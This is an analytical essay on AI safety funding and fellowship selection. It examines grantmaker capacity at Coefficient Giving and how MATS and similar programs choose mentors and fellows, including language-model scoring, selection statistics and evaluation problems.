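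Marcus Abramovitch roughly calculated that 1,400 people working full time on AI safety and 50 grantmakers make 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations if the average organisation has ten staff. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and do not need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it would be better to count the people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was not convinced, and said that a surplus of money could equally mean that some grantmakers should do direct work themselves.

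The ratio looks low for people who mostly renew grants to organisations, especially as programs like MATS let one grantmaker cover 120 fellows at once. It is less surprising if grantmakers spend months looking for someone to start a new organisation. Muehlhauser expected new hires on his team to spend most of their time on such searches and on strategy.

Scott Alexander, a writer who has evaluated grants for SFF, objected that spending money well should not be so hard. He named five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could each absorb another $10 million. SFF brings in part-time evaluators who investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it does not.

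Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

- It wants money from other funders, to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for a renewal or expansion that nobody has time to investigate.

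Only the last two reasons are shortages of grantmakers. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap each reason explains. The first reason clearly applies to MATS, at least, because so much of its money comes from Coefficient Giving.

One commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving did not investigate less. Its grantmakers form detailed views of their own before recommending a grant, and Buhl suggested that lowering this standard might be better than hiring. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders already investigate less rigorously than they did a year earlier, though he admitted that this did not fully answer the question. In the model, Buhl's suggestion lowers t, which reduces the benefit of bundling. If a funder spent one hour on each of 420 applications, a program grant would save it only about 320 hours.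 Another commenter, Jay K, noted that legal and operating costs would still rise with the number of grants, however quickly the funder approved them.

The hiring standard is another choice that keeps grantmakers scarce. Coefficient Giving received over 1,500 applications in the 2026 round, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted under the article. Muehlhauser said that rounds often end with too few people above the bar, and that managers' time is also scarce. Mendel, writing about an earlier round, feared that lowering the bar a lot would cause slow, diffuse harm, but conceded that his team might be making the wrong tradeoff.

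Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the field had plenty of money and not many strong applicants. If so, more people to read applications would not help much, and the case for hiring depends on whether grantmakers can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. Mendel gives the example of two researchers who eventually received $1 million and founded Theorem, a company working on formal software verification. One of them had originally asked him for $10,000 of computing, and they told him they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Scher wanted much more evidence than has appeared in public, and one success chosen by the grantmaker involved does not provide it. If this kind of work usually fails, the hours that bundling saves are worth much less than one would infer from the sums per grantmaker.

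### How quick is a renewal?

The model treats P as small, and Abramovitch thought that renewing a grant to MATS should mostly mean reviewing its plans and signing off. Coefficient Giving describes a slower process, in which a renewal involves another investigation that is similar to the first but focuses more on progress since the last grant, and is only sometimes faster or simpler. The funder may skip the opening stage if the new grant is not much larger than the old one, but the general support grant to MATS was far too large to qualify.

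Multi-year commitments usually take four to six months to investigate. Grantees also seem to have more work to do than before. When the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, it estimated that the process would take 2 to 10 hours of a grantee's time, compared with about 20 now. It also said then that investigating an organisation it knew well could take a week or less.

Grantmakers choose to spend some of this extra time. According to cb, they use renewals to comment on plans, suggest expansions and help with important hires. This may benefit the organisation, but it means that a funder does not necessarily spend fewer hours on a grantee it trusts.

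Slow renewals barely change how much time the funder saves. Open Philanthropy made at least 22 grants for six MATS cohorts between 2022 and 2024. If each grant took 40 hours, the total would be about 150 hours per cohort, a tenth of what the direct grants would have taken. A two-year grant covering five cohorts would take 60 hours per cohort even if the investigation took 300 hours.

The delay caused by a grant investigation is a bigger problem than the hours it takes. A late program grant can hold up a whole cohort, while a late direct grant holds up one person. If the current MATS grant ends in May 2027, a four-to-six-month investigation has to begin between November 2026 and January 2027. MATS closed applications for its summer 2026 cohort in January 2026. If it keeps the same schedule, it will be reviewing applicants for summer 2027 before it knows whether it can pay them.

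## Who does the selecting once the grant is made?

At MATS, program staff share the selecting with outside advisors and mentors. Staff pick the advisors, who rate the researchers applying to be mentors, and then staff decide which of those researchers get fellows and how many. A language model scores the fellowship applicants using criteria set by staff, and mentors choose among those who score well. The person who accepts a particular fellow is usually a mentor, who works outside MATS and often at an AI company.

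### Choosing the mentors

For MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort (7.0), 87 researchers applied to be mentors. They asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have room for 80, so it had to refuse nearly two thirds of the requested places before any mentor chose a fellow.

MATS calls its method a "chain of trust". Advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their own projects, with MATS staff overseeing each step. This way, MATS does not need in-house experts in every branch of AI safety, as long as it can recognise experts elsewhere.

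Staff drew up a list of about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 of them, and found 12 who were available. The advisors worked at safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations. They mostly rated researchers in their own fields, giving each a score out of 10 and suggesting how many fellows that person should have. The median application had four reviews, and only one application, which arrived late, had fewer than three.

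As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted researchers with an average rating of 7 or higher and some of those between 5 and 7. In that middle band, it looked for people who would make the cohort's research more varied, partly to counter the advisors' biases. For neglected areas, it paid most attention to the advisors who specialised in them. It set the two cut-offs partly to reach a total of about 80 fellows. A returning mentor's allocation also depended on ratings from earlier fellows and from research managers.

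The advisors had less power than "advisors select mentors" suggests. An average rating above 7 made acceptance almost certain, but staff chose the advisors, set the cut-offs, picked from the middle band and divided up the places. With only four ratings, one advisor can also change the result. If three advisors give someone an 8 and the fourth gives a 3, the average drops to 6.75, and staff have to decide on someone who would otherwise almost certainly have been accepted.

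MATS at first kept the advisors' names private, as in anonymous peer review, hoping they would give franker ratings. When it described the process publicly, a commenter objected that outsiders could check almost nothing about the advisors' judgement if they knew only how many came from AI companies or think tanks, and suggested letting advisors choose to be named. MATS later published some of their names. It also said that the integrity of the process depended on its own team and its main funders, much as a journal's depends on its editors. On that view, a funder that has made a grant still has to check how MATS chooses.

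Competition for mentor positions at MATS has become much tougher. The program accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026.

MATS wants one person to run mentor selection three or four times a year, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). The manager will recruit mentors, collect the views of advisors and a Mentor Selection Committee, and propose how many fellows each mentor and research agenda should get. MATS leadership has to approve the result. The manager will have to consider, for example, whether to support more work on AI control (using AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm) or on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems).

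The advert describes the role as "closest in spirit to grantmaking", which seems right. MATS supports about 300 fellows a year, so at Kidd's figure of $40,800 for each additional fellow, this manager will propose how to divide about $12 million a year. A foundation's grantmaker would also have to decide how to divide money between control and agent foundations, but the program grant has moved that decision into MATS.

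### The shift to central review

Most of the public detail on how MATS chooses fellows comes from a 10 May 2026 analysis of MATS data. The analysis has no byline and is on a standalone website, but it uses internal application records and mentor evaluations from five cohorts, which an outsider would be unlikely to have.

The author was probably Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The notes on method mention saving a caveat to "project memory" and cite a CLAUDE.md file, the standard name for the instructions people give Claude's coding tool. Someone at MATS was evidently checking the work, because the notes credit a person called Sanyu with spotting a fault in the application form. Sanyu is almost certainly the program manager who runs the application process, profiled in MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*.

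The raw counts are probably accurate, since they come from MATS's own records, but the analysis is careless in places. It describes the summer 2026 cohort as having just started, though at least one of its streams was not due to begin in-person work for another three weeks. It also gives two different totals for the applicants who reached mentors.

In the early years, mentors did nearly all the reviewing. Applicants for the summer 2022 program had to answer questions set by individual mentors, according to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. The system was much the same for summer 2024. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant recalls answering questions from 13 mentors and getting interviews with three of them. The applicant then accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they had not had time to answer.

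MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that each stream still reviewed its own applicants in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0. MATS partly centralized its review for cohort 9.0, in winter 2026. Applicants filled in one general form and then applied separately to each stream. Central reviewers scored them on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. People did this scoring, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*. In cohort 10.0, a language model took over the central scoring, and most applicants needed a high enough score before any mentor would see their applications.

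The number of applicants explains much of this. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports 878 applicants for cohort 7.0 and 2,210 for cohort 10.0 (2,203 after removing duplicates). MATS deliberately attracted more applicants than mentors could review, then used the score to reduce the pool to a manageable size.

Central review saves mentors time, but a single low score can keep an application from all of them. When the mentors in each stream read their own applications, an applicant rejected by one mentor could still interest another.

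### Who turned down whom in summer 2026

The table follows the stages in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* and adds who made each cut.

| Stage | People remaining | Turned down at this stage | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 212 | Language model |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 1,187 | Mostly the composite score |
| Got an interview, a test or a ranking | 519 | 285 | Mentors |
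| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 330 | Mentors |
| Received an offer | 126 | 63, all waitlisted | Matching, within the places available |

Staff and their software mostly decided which applicants would be considered, and mentors then chose among them. The model's screening and scoring eliminated about two thirds of the 2,077 people who did not get an offer. But mentors were more selective. An applicant had a 36% chance of getting past the central stages, and those who did had a 16% chance of an offer.

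These shares depend on the 804 figure. Elsewhere the analysis counts 1,059 people who applied to streams at the mentor stage, and it doesn't reconcile the two numbers. Some of the gap may be people MATS let through by other routes. Using 1,059, the central stages would account for 55% of the rejections, and 12% of the people who reached mentors would have received an offer.

### How the composite score worked

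MATS used the first screen only to remove people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. The next stage mattered much more. For the empirical track, which covers machine-learning experiments and attracted about three quarters of applicants, the model read each person's materials and sorted their skills into three levels: familiar, applied and expert. It graded them on several attributes, and MATS combined the grades like this:

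- Composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The relevance multiplier was 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it was distant.

Suppose two applicants both get 4 for research skills. One has already worked on the stream's subject, so her score adds 0.50 × 1.0 × 4 = 2.0 points to her composite. The other has done only distantly related research, so his adds 0.50 × 0.60 × 4 = 1.2 points. To make up the difference, he would need to beat her by about 2.3 points on technical execution. MATS does not require experience in AI safety, but this formula gives a sizeable advantage to people who have done similar work.

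According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the formula for the policy and technical governance tracks replaced technical execution with analytical communication and had two relevance multipliers, one for policy and one for technical subjects.

MATS chose the weights for the empirical track by judgement, without fitting them to data. In *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS later calculated which weights would best predict the mentors' rankings. Mathematics rises to 23%, from 7% in the formula MATS used, and machine-learning engineering falls from 17.5% to zero. Mentors apparently cared more about mathematics than MATS had assumed.

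The practical effect was small. When one applicant whom mentors ranked was compared with one they did not, the original score put the ranked applicant higher 67% of the time, and the fitted score did so 71% of the time. The test covers only applicants who reached the mentors, so engineering skill may look useless partly because the original score had already removed most people who lacked it. A score that agrees with mentors also may not predict good research.

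MATS passed some applicants to mentors even though their composite scores were too low. It advanced 14 because their coding test results were in the top 10%, and another 118 because the model had recommended them for particular streams. Mentors ranked 13 of the 118, according to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. So the score was excluding at least a few people whom mentors wanted. It is hard to say how many more there were, because mentors never saw most of the applicants it excluded.

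Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who mentors a stream, runs a separate process with an earlier deadline. For summer 2026 he planned to take about 32 applicants into a five-week online program and then choose about eight of them for the full fellowship. Watching applicants do research for weeks gives him much better evidence than an application form, but it takes far more of everyone's time.

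### How mentors made their choices

Judging by the figures in MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, people who reached the mentor stage applied to an average of about eight streams each, or nearly 9,000 applications in total. If mentors spent 15 minutes reading each one, that would have taken them about 2,200 hours. The estimate of 1,900 hours for the whole round assumed three streams per applicant, so with eight it would rise to about 3,500. The real figure may be lower, because a mentor with hundreds of applications and a few places probably rejects many in a minute or two.

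The language model gave mentors a recommendation on each application, but this rarely helped much. It recommended advancing 91% of applications, and streams ranked only 3% of those. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that 97.7% of the rankings went to people the model had recommended, compared with the 91% or so expected if it had approved the same share of applications at random. Its strong recommendations were somewhat more informative. Mentors ranked 6% of the people who got one, compared with 2% of those who got a weaker recommendation.

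Mentors also ranked applicants differently from the composite. In the typical stream, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.20, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. It was above 0.5 in some streams and negative in others, according to MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses*. Part of the disagreement is statistical, because most low scorers were already out of the pool and the remaining applicants were harder to tell apart, but mentors were clearly making their own decisions too.

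MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that many empirical streams also used a test of research taste, in which about 394 applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. Anthropic designed the take-home test for the large stream it shares with Redwood Research, OpenAI and others, so an AI company helped set the standard for that stream's applicants to a fellowship that philanthropists pay for.

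If two streams want the same person in the final matching, her preferences can decide between them. This probably did not happen often, since streams made about 257 rankings of 189 people, and most of those people must have been ranked by only one stream.

Of the 126 people who received offers, 108 accepted. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* shows that 37% of them joined their first-choice stream and 61% joined one of their top three. Another page of the analysis puts the top-three figure at 73% because it excludes 18 people who joined a stream not on their list. Many of those 18 had never submitted a list, so 73% is probably a better measure of how well the matching followed stated preferences.

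### The process now

For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS moved some testing ahead of the mentor stage. Empirical applicants who pass the general application now take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, and only those who do well go on to apply to streams. In summer 2026, each stream decided whether to use the research-taste test. MATS can now base its early cuts on applicants' work in these assessments as well as what they say about themselves.

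Selection for the other tracks has become simpler. MATS tells applicants in theory or policy that they go straight from the general application to choosing streams. Mentors in those tracks therefore review people after a single central screen.

The general application includes two long answers of about 200 to 600 words each and a 20-minute reasoning test covering numbers, probability and spatial problems. Some tracks ask up to three more questions. Applicants also name two references, whom MATS contacts at the next stage and only for selected candidates. With the coding assessment and the streams' own questions, an applicant to an empirical track could easily spend a full working day on the application before the first interview. Mentors reviewed applications from October to early November, and MATS planned to send offers by mid-November, about ten weeks after the deadline.

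MATS has also hired a specialist, Bret Homer, to lead the sourcing, selection and matching of fellows. MATS's page *Bret Homer* lists a doctorate in industrial-organisational psychology and earlier work on selection systems at Longview Philanthropy and elsewhere. Few funders could justify hiring such a specialist for their small grants alone, but a program that processes thousands of applications a year can.

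Staff have more control over extensions than over the original places. A fellow's mentor evaluates them and a selection committee gives its views, but senior staff make the evaluation decisions, according to MATS's *Program Coordinator, Main Program* (2026). For some fellows, the extension is the larger of the two funding decisions. The MATS residency team itself also reviews applications for the new senior residency, and consults advisors when it thinks that would help.

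### Other programs

GovAI, the AI policy centre in London, leaves selection to program staff. Its research managers grade applications, interview candidates and recommend whom to admit. Each then looks after about 15 fellows. GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* gives an acceptance rate of 0.5%. For a cohort of about 45, that would mean around 9,000 applicants, four times as many as MATS had in summer 2026.

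GovAI applicants submit a written application, and some also take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. Next come a paid work test, then an interview and reference checks. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before choosing their own topic, and GovAI pairs each one with a supervisor. GovAI's research managers have no projects of their own to staff, so they have less reason than MATS mentors to favour someone who fits a particular agenda, but a mentor may be better at judging whether someone can do a specific kind of technical work.

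SPAR, a part-time program that pairs beginners with more experienced researchers, gives mentors nearly all the power. They propose a project, write the application questions and accept as many people as they like, or nobody. In *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, SPAR tells them, "You make all the decisions here". SPAR expects mentors to have credentials for leading the project they propose, but otherwise its staff mostly handle publicity and administration, which is close to how MATS used to work.

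When a company runs the fellowship, it can do all the selecting itself. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September 2026, with its own researchers as mentors, and told applicants that it would review all submissions (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic has given more of the work to an outside organisation, Constellation, which managed applications and interviews for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026. Candidates went through reference checks, technical assessments and a research discussion. Anthropic does not say who makes the final decision. It looks for people who would be interested in working there full-time, so selection is also an early stage of recruitment. After selection, Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas and fellows choose among them.

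| Program | Who screens applicants | Who makes the final choice | When a mentor gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | Language model, using staff criteria | Mentors, through matching | Before the offer |
| GovAI | Program staff | Program staff | After admission |
| SPAR | Mentors | Mentors | From the start |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Constellation | Not stated | After selection, for matching |

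Constellation runs Astra, recruits for Anthropic, and hosts both Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows in Berkeley. OpenAI also gave applicants a Constellation email address for questions, which suggests that Constellation helps with its recruiting too. Someone who applies to all three programs may therefore deal with some of the same recruiters each time.

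## How well do programs choose, and can a funder tell?

The May 2026 analysis of MATS's internal data found that the program can predict fairly well which applicants its mentors will want, but much less well which fellows those mentors will rate highly once the work begins. These findings are easy to misread because mentors only rate the people who got in. Coefficient Giving has much the same difficulty when it decides whether to renew a program grant.

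### Predicting who gets chosen

The analysis mostly measures prediction with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. Guessing would give 0.5, and a score that always put the ranked applicant higher would give 1.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track and 0.68 for the 791 who reached mentors.

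The AUC of 0.82 is partly circular because it counts 892 people whom no stream could rank. They never reached mentors, mainly because their composite scores were low. The two AUCs imply that ranked applicants outscored this group about 93% of the time, which mostly reflects MATS's own cut-off. The AUC of 0.68 is a fairer measure of how well the score matches mentors' preferences.

MATS wants to rely more heavily on the score. Its *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends a firm cut-off around the 30th to 40th percentile of applicants who reach mentors, arguing that mentors almost never rank anyone below it. The paper's figures contradict that claim. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth and 30% of the third-lowest tenth, compared with 38% of the top tenth. A cut-off at the 40th percentile would have excluded 33 of the 130 applicants mentors ranked in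 that sample, about a quarter of those they wanted.

Some of those 33 may have reached mentors by a special route. Neel Nanda's stream had 14 trainees whose composite scores were too low to advance normally. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that 57% of them were ranked, mostly through his separate process. That process includes weeks of trial research, so he probably knew things about these people that their applications did not show.

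### Predicting who does well

Mentors rate each fellow out of 10 on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". MATS averages the four ratings and compares the average with the information it had when the fellow applied.

In cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, applicants took a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission in all three cohorts, but not the ratings. The admission finding is less surprising than the ratings finding, since reviewers could take test scores into account.

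MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* looks at the coding test together with education, counts of skills at different levels and, in the two later cohorts, scores from central review. The fourth column of the table shows how much of the variance in ratings between fellows these features explain. The last column estimates how much the same number of meaningless features would explain by chance.

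| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and ratings (correlation) | Variance explained by all features | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% | 9% |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% | 14% |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% | 17% |

MATS writes in its summary that application features explain "at most ~25%" of the variance, but the figures for two of the three models are higher. All three figures are also inflated, because each model fits five to nine features to only 55 to 67 fellows. The standard correction lowers them to roughly zero, 23% and 12%.

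Most of what remains probably comes from the human reviewers. Their four scores alone explained 16% of the variance in MATS 8.0 and 18% in MATS 9.0. When MATS had a language model sort the same fellows' skills into levels, the number of skills at each level explained only 5% and 6%. MATS calls this comparison unfair because its full 2026 scoring system does much more with those levels than count them. Even so, MATS moved from a human method with some evidence behind it to an automated one that it had not tested against ratings.

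In MATS 9.0, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 in mentor evaluations, compared with 7.31 for the rest. But MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that knowing the type of referee did not measurably improve predictions based on the reviewers' scores.

Predictions of later publications look better, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*. But MATS fitted and tested each model on the same people, only 21 in one case, so the models would probably do worse with new fellows.

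### Why a useful test can look useless

Suppose ten people apply to a program, and this is how they would rank on a test and in their later research if all of them took part (10 is best).

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Research | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Across all ten, the correlation between test and research is 0.90. If the program admits only the four with the best test results, G to J, the correlation among them is exactly zero. Because of this problem, called range restriction, the program would conclude that its test was worthless, even though the test had picked out the four best researchers.

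When a program is as selective as MATS, the correlation between scores and performance can be much weaker among those admitted than in the whole pool. If a score had a correlation of 0.5 with performance in the whole pool and a program took the top 6% on that score, the correlation among those admitted would be about 0.2, assuming normal distributions. It is hard to distinguish that from zero with 70 fellows.

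MATS admits people on more than their coding scores, which causes another distortion. A weak coder usually needs some other strength to get in, while a brilliant coder can get in with less knowledge of AI safety. Among the people admitted, coding skill can then appear unrelated to performance, or even harmful. The 8.0 ratings fit this explanation. Better coders got lower ratings for AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (a correlation of −0.33 for each), but coding skill was almost unrelated to ratings for research execution (−0.08).

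MATS's analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The data suggest that a few extra points should not decide between two good applicants. But they provide little evidence about what would happen if MATS admitted many people who did badly on the test, because it has admitted few of them. MATS still gives a coding assessment to empirical applicants for January 2027.

Some people who do badly on such tests turn out well. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, recalls taking part in a machine-learning bootcamp after probably missing its usual standard on the coding test.

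Range restriction also affects the one comparison with an outside test. The large stream that Anthropic and OpenAI help run set its own five-hour research-engineering task, which 87 applicants completed. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the composite score and the task result, with an uncertainty range from −0.17 to 0.26. But these 87 applicants had already passed several cuts. The stream clearly relied on its own task. The six people it made offers to averaged about 32 points, compared with 22 for the 80 it rejected after the task.

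No one has yet published a test of the 2026 scoring system against fellows' performance. Cohort 10.0 was just starting when MATS ran the analysis, so its fellows had no mentor ratings. Mentors have presumably rated them by now.

### What the ratings measure

The four ratings overlap too much to count as four independent pieces of evidence. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single general factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in them, depending on the cohort. If the ratings were unrelated, it would account for about 25%. MATS attributes the overlap to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow affects every rating. The ratings may also overlap because the best fellows are good at several things. A second factor accounts for another 21% to 23% in every cohort, so mentors seem to make some finer distinctions.

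MATS also has reviewers grade the research plan that each fellow writes during the program. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* gives correlations between these grades and mentor ratings of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 for cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, and roughly zero between the grades and later publications. The reviewers may be judging something different from the mentors, such as how much a plan would reduce risk. But a funder who saw only the plan grades could form a very different view of who did well from one who saw only the mentor ratings.

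Researchers often disagree about what good safety research looks like. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten safety researchers from MATS and Constellation to judge research proposals. When two proposals answered the same question, other researchers agreed with a judge's preference only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. After the judges discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for judgements they felt very confident about, but was still only 49% overall. An AI model wrote these proposals, so they may have been more alike than real applicants are. Disagreement between judges is a problem for direct grants too, since grantmakers also have to judge proposals.

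Assessments of people also change over time. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". In MATS cohort 8.0, the middle half of mentor ratings lay between 6.6 and 7.8. If those ratings are as unstable, a later rating could have put many fellows in a different quarter of the cohort.

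### Have the fellows improved?

MATS's average ratings have changed little, even as its selection has become more central.

| Cohort | Mean rating | Rated 8 or higher | How MATS reviewed applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 7.20 | 22% | By stream |
| 7.0 | 7.34 | 33% | By stream |
| 8.0 | 7.16 | 25% | By stream |
| 9.0 | 7.52 | 40% | Partly central |

MATS sees no clear jump in quality from these figures. That may be slightly too pessimistic about 9.0, which has the highest figure in both columns, but one good cohort is weak evidence for a new system. The mentors also change from cohort to cohort, and MATS itself had to calculate the overall rating for 9.0.

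More importantly, a stable average does not show that the quality of fellows has stayed the same. A mentor probably gives a 7 to a fellow who is good compared with other recent fellows. If fellows all get better or all get worse, that standard moves with them and the average stays the same.

People close to MATS disagree about whether its participants have improved. Before the winter 2026 cohort, Ryan Kidd said the bar had risen with every program, and that mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements had consistently improved. The published ratings for MATS 6.0 to 8.0 do not show a consistent rise, though he may also have had earlier cohorts in mind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thought it obvious that the typical participant had got worse. He said that by the end of a program, half of the participants could not really explain why AI might be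 an existential risk.

Kidd disagreed about the half, but said Habryka was basically correct to suspect that any rise in the ratings came from having more mentors who mainly want machine-learning skill. Kidd thought it was good that fellows now spend more time on experiments than on strategy documents. So the ratings show how well fellows meet their mentors' needs, and a funder that wants something else from the program cannot rely on them.

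The average rating of fellows may also be the wrong thing to track. After the summer 2023 program, someone at MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of the impact. Losing two of those fellows would hardly change the average rating of a hundred people.

### What the funder can see

A grantmaker who approves 50 direct grants can later check each of those 50 judgements against what happened. If she funds a program instead, she makes one judgement, about the organisation, and the results depend on other people's choices.

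Programs produce plenty of evidence, but much of it comes from people with reasons to be positive. MATS reports that its winter 2023–24 fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.2 out of 10 on average, but their satisfaction doesn't show that the program chose the right people. MATS received 123 replies to a 2025 alumni survey and warns that they lean towards engaged and successful alumni.

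Publications are a more objective measure, but they take time to appear. By May 2026, 62% of fellows whose last cohort was 6.0 had published something, compared with 14% of those from 9.0, who had only had about six months. Among fellows who took the 6.1 extension, the figure was 94%, but they had more funded time and MATS had chosen them for the extension. None of these figures can separate the effect of good selection from that of good mentoring or of advantages the fellows already had.

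The public evidence leaves out the rejected applicants. MATS turned down more than 2,000 people for summer 2026, and outsiders can't see how they have done since or whether a mentor overlooked a stronger applicant. A funder could ask for records on these applicants, or for the reasons behind a sample of mentors' choices, but doing so would take some of the time that the program grant was supposed to save.

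Coefficient Giving may already know much more than it publishes. Replying to Thomas-Walters's article, Kidd said the funder had carried out several highly detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact. Another program, ML4Good, had used its impact assessment only in a funding application, but published it after reading the same article.

Grantmakers have a stake in the answer when they evaluate a program they have already funded. One reader also objected that choosing the best available grant is different from measuring what a program changed. Coefficient Giving has published one such measurement, an estimate for a separate set of grants to career programs. The average modelled return, weighted by grant size, was about 5,500 times the money spent, though Coefficient Giving called these estimates early and uncertain. It also found that applicants monitored their outcomes in very different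 ways, and said it was considering a project to set clearer standards.

Coefficient Giving supplies nearly all of MATS's cash, so its main sanction is cutting funding, which could shrink or close the program. It has no obvious way to correct one mentor's poor choice of fellow, so it has to trust the selection system, including the people who advise on mentors.

### Should the advisors be anonymous?

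Habryka objected when MATS kept its advisors' names private. He said publishing the names would make it easier to check the advisors' judgement and would give outsiders particular people to hold accountable.

Kidd replied that MATS had promised not to identify advisors without their consent, and that advisors who had to go public might fear reprisals. But he thought a list of names without the ratings might be enough, and offered to discuss it with them.

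Habryka accepted that there was a tradeoff. He argued for voluntary disclosure, saying that only a minority of SFF's recommenders had made their identities public and that even this had helped. He was less impressed by MATS's comparison with anonymous peer review, which he called a recent invention without a great track record. He said that journals had not kept their referees anonymous for most of the history of science.

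MATS's later decision to name some of its advisors seems a reasonable compromise. Names let outsiders check whether the advisors all come from the same few organisations, while the ratings stay private. But the field is small, and many advisors presumably know the people they rate. MATS says it takes conflicts of interest into account, which outsiders cannot check without seeing who rated whom. Its main funder could check by asking to see the ratings in confidence.

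### When mentors choose their own assistants

By design, mentors at MATS pick fellows to work on the mentors' own research, and philanthropists fund those fellows. In most grantmaking, this would be a clear conflict of interest.

Kidd defends letting mentors choose fellows. "Mentors, not fellows, are MATS' main client," he wrote to a reader who had proposed admitting some fellows at random. MATS does not pay its mentors, the best ones will only work with very strong people, and he thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. MATS cannot make a mentor take someone, and it could lose the mentor by trying. Mentors also have good reason to choose carefully because a poor choice wastes months of their supervision time, which is much more than a grantmaker loses by backing the wrong person.

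A mentor mainly needs someone who can do a particular project well for a few months, while the funder presumably cares about the next ten years of that person's work. Streams appear to choose for their own needs. According to MATS, interpretability streams (which study what happens inside a model) gave most weight to mathematics and research skill, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. This is sensible for each stream, but nobody at the final stage is responsible for choosing whoever would be most valuable to the field in the long run.

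The conflict also affects the evidence. The mentor who chose a fellow later rates that fellow, and may not want to admit a bad choice. These ratings also inform decisions about extensions, so a mentor who wants to keep an assistant for another six months has a reason to rate them generously. If the mentor works at an AI company that is hiring, the fellowship can also serve as a long job trial that the company does not pay for.

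MATS has some checks on its mentors. Staff control how many places each mentor gets, and they look at how a mentor's earlier fellows turned out before choosing mentors for later rounds. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and its recommendations to the field included standardized mentor evaluations. These would make mentors' ratings easier to compare, but mentors would still be rating fellows they chose themselves. A second rating from someone who had no part in choosing the fellow would help more. Research managers seem well placed to give one, since they already meet most fellows every week.

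### Has anyone outside checked?

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programs, reviewed what 17 of them had published. The 17 included MATS, Astra, the Anthropic Fellows Program, ERA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS and some taught courses.

- None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group.
- None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began.
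- Two had given the response rate for the survey behind their claims.
- One had published a full cost per outcome.

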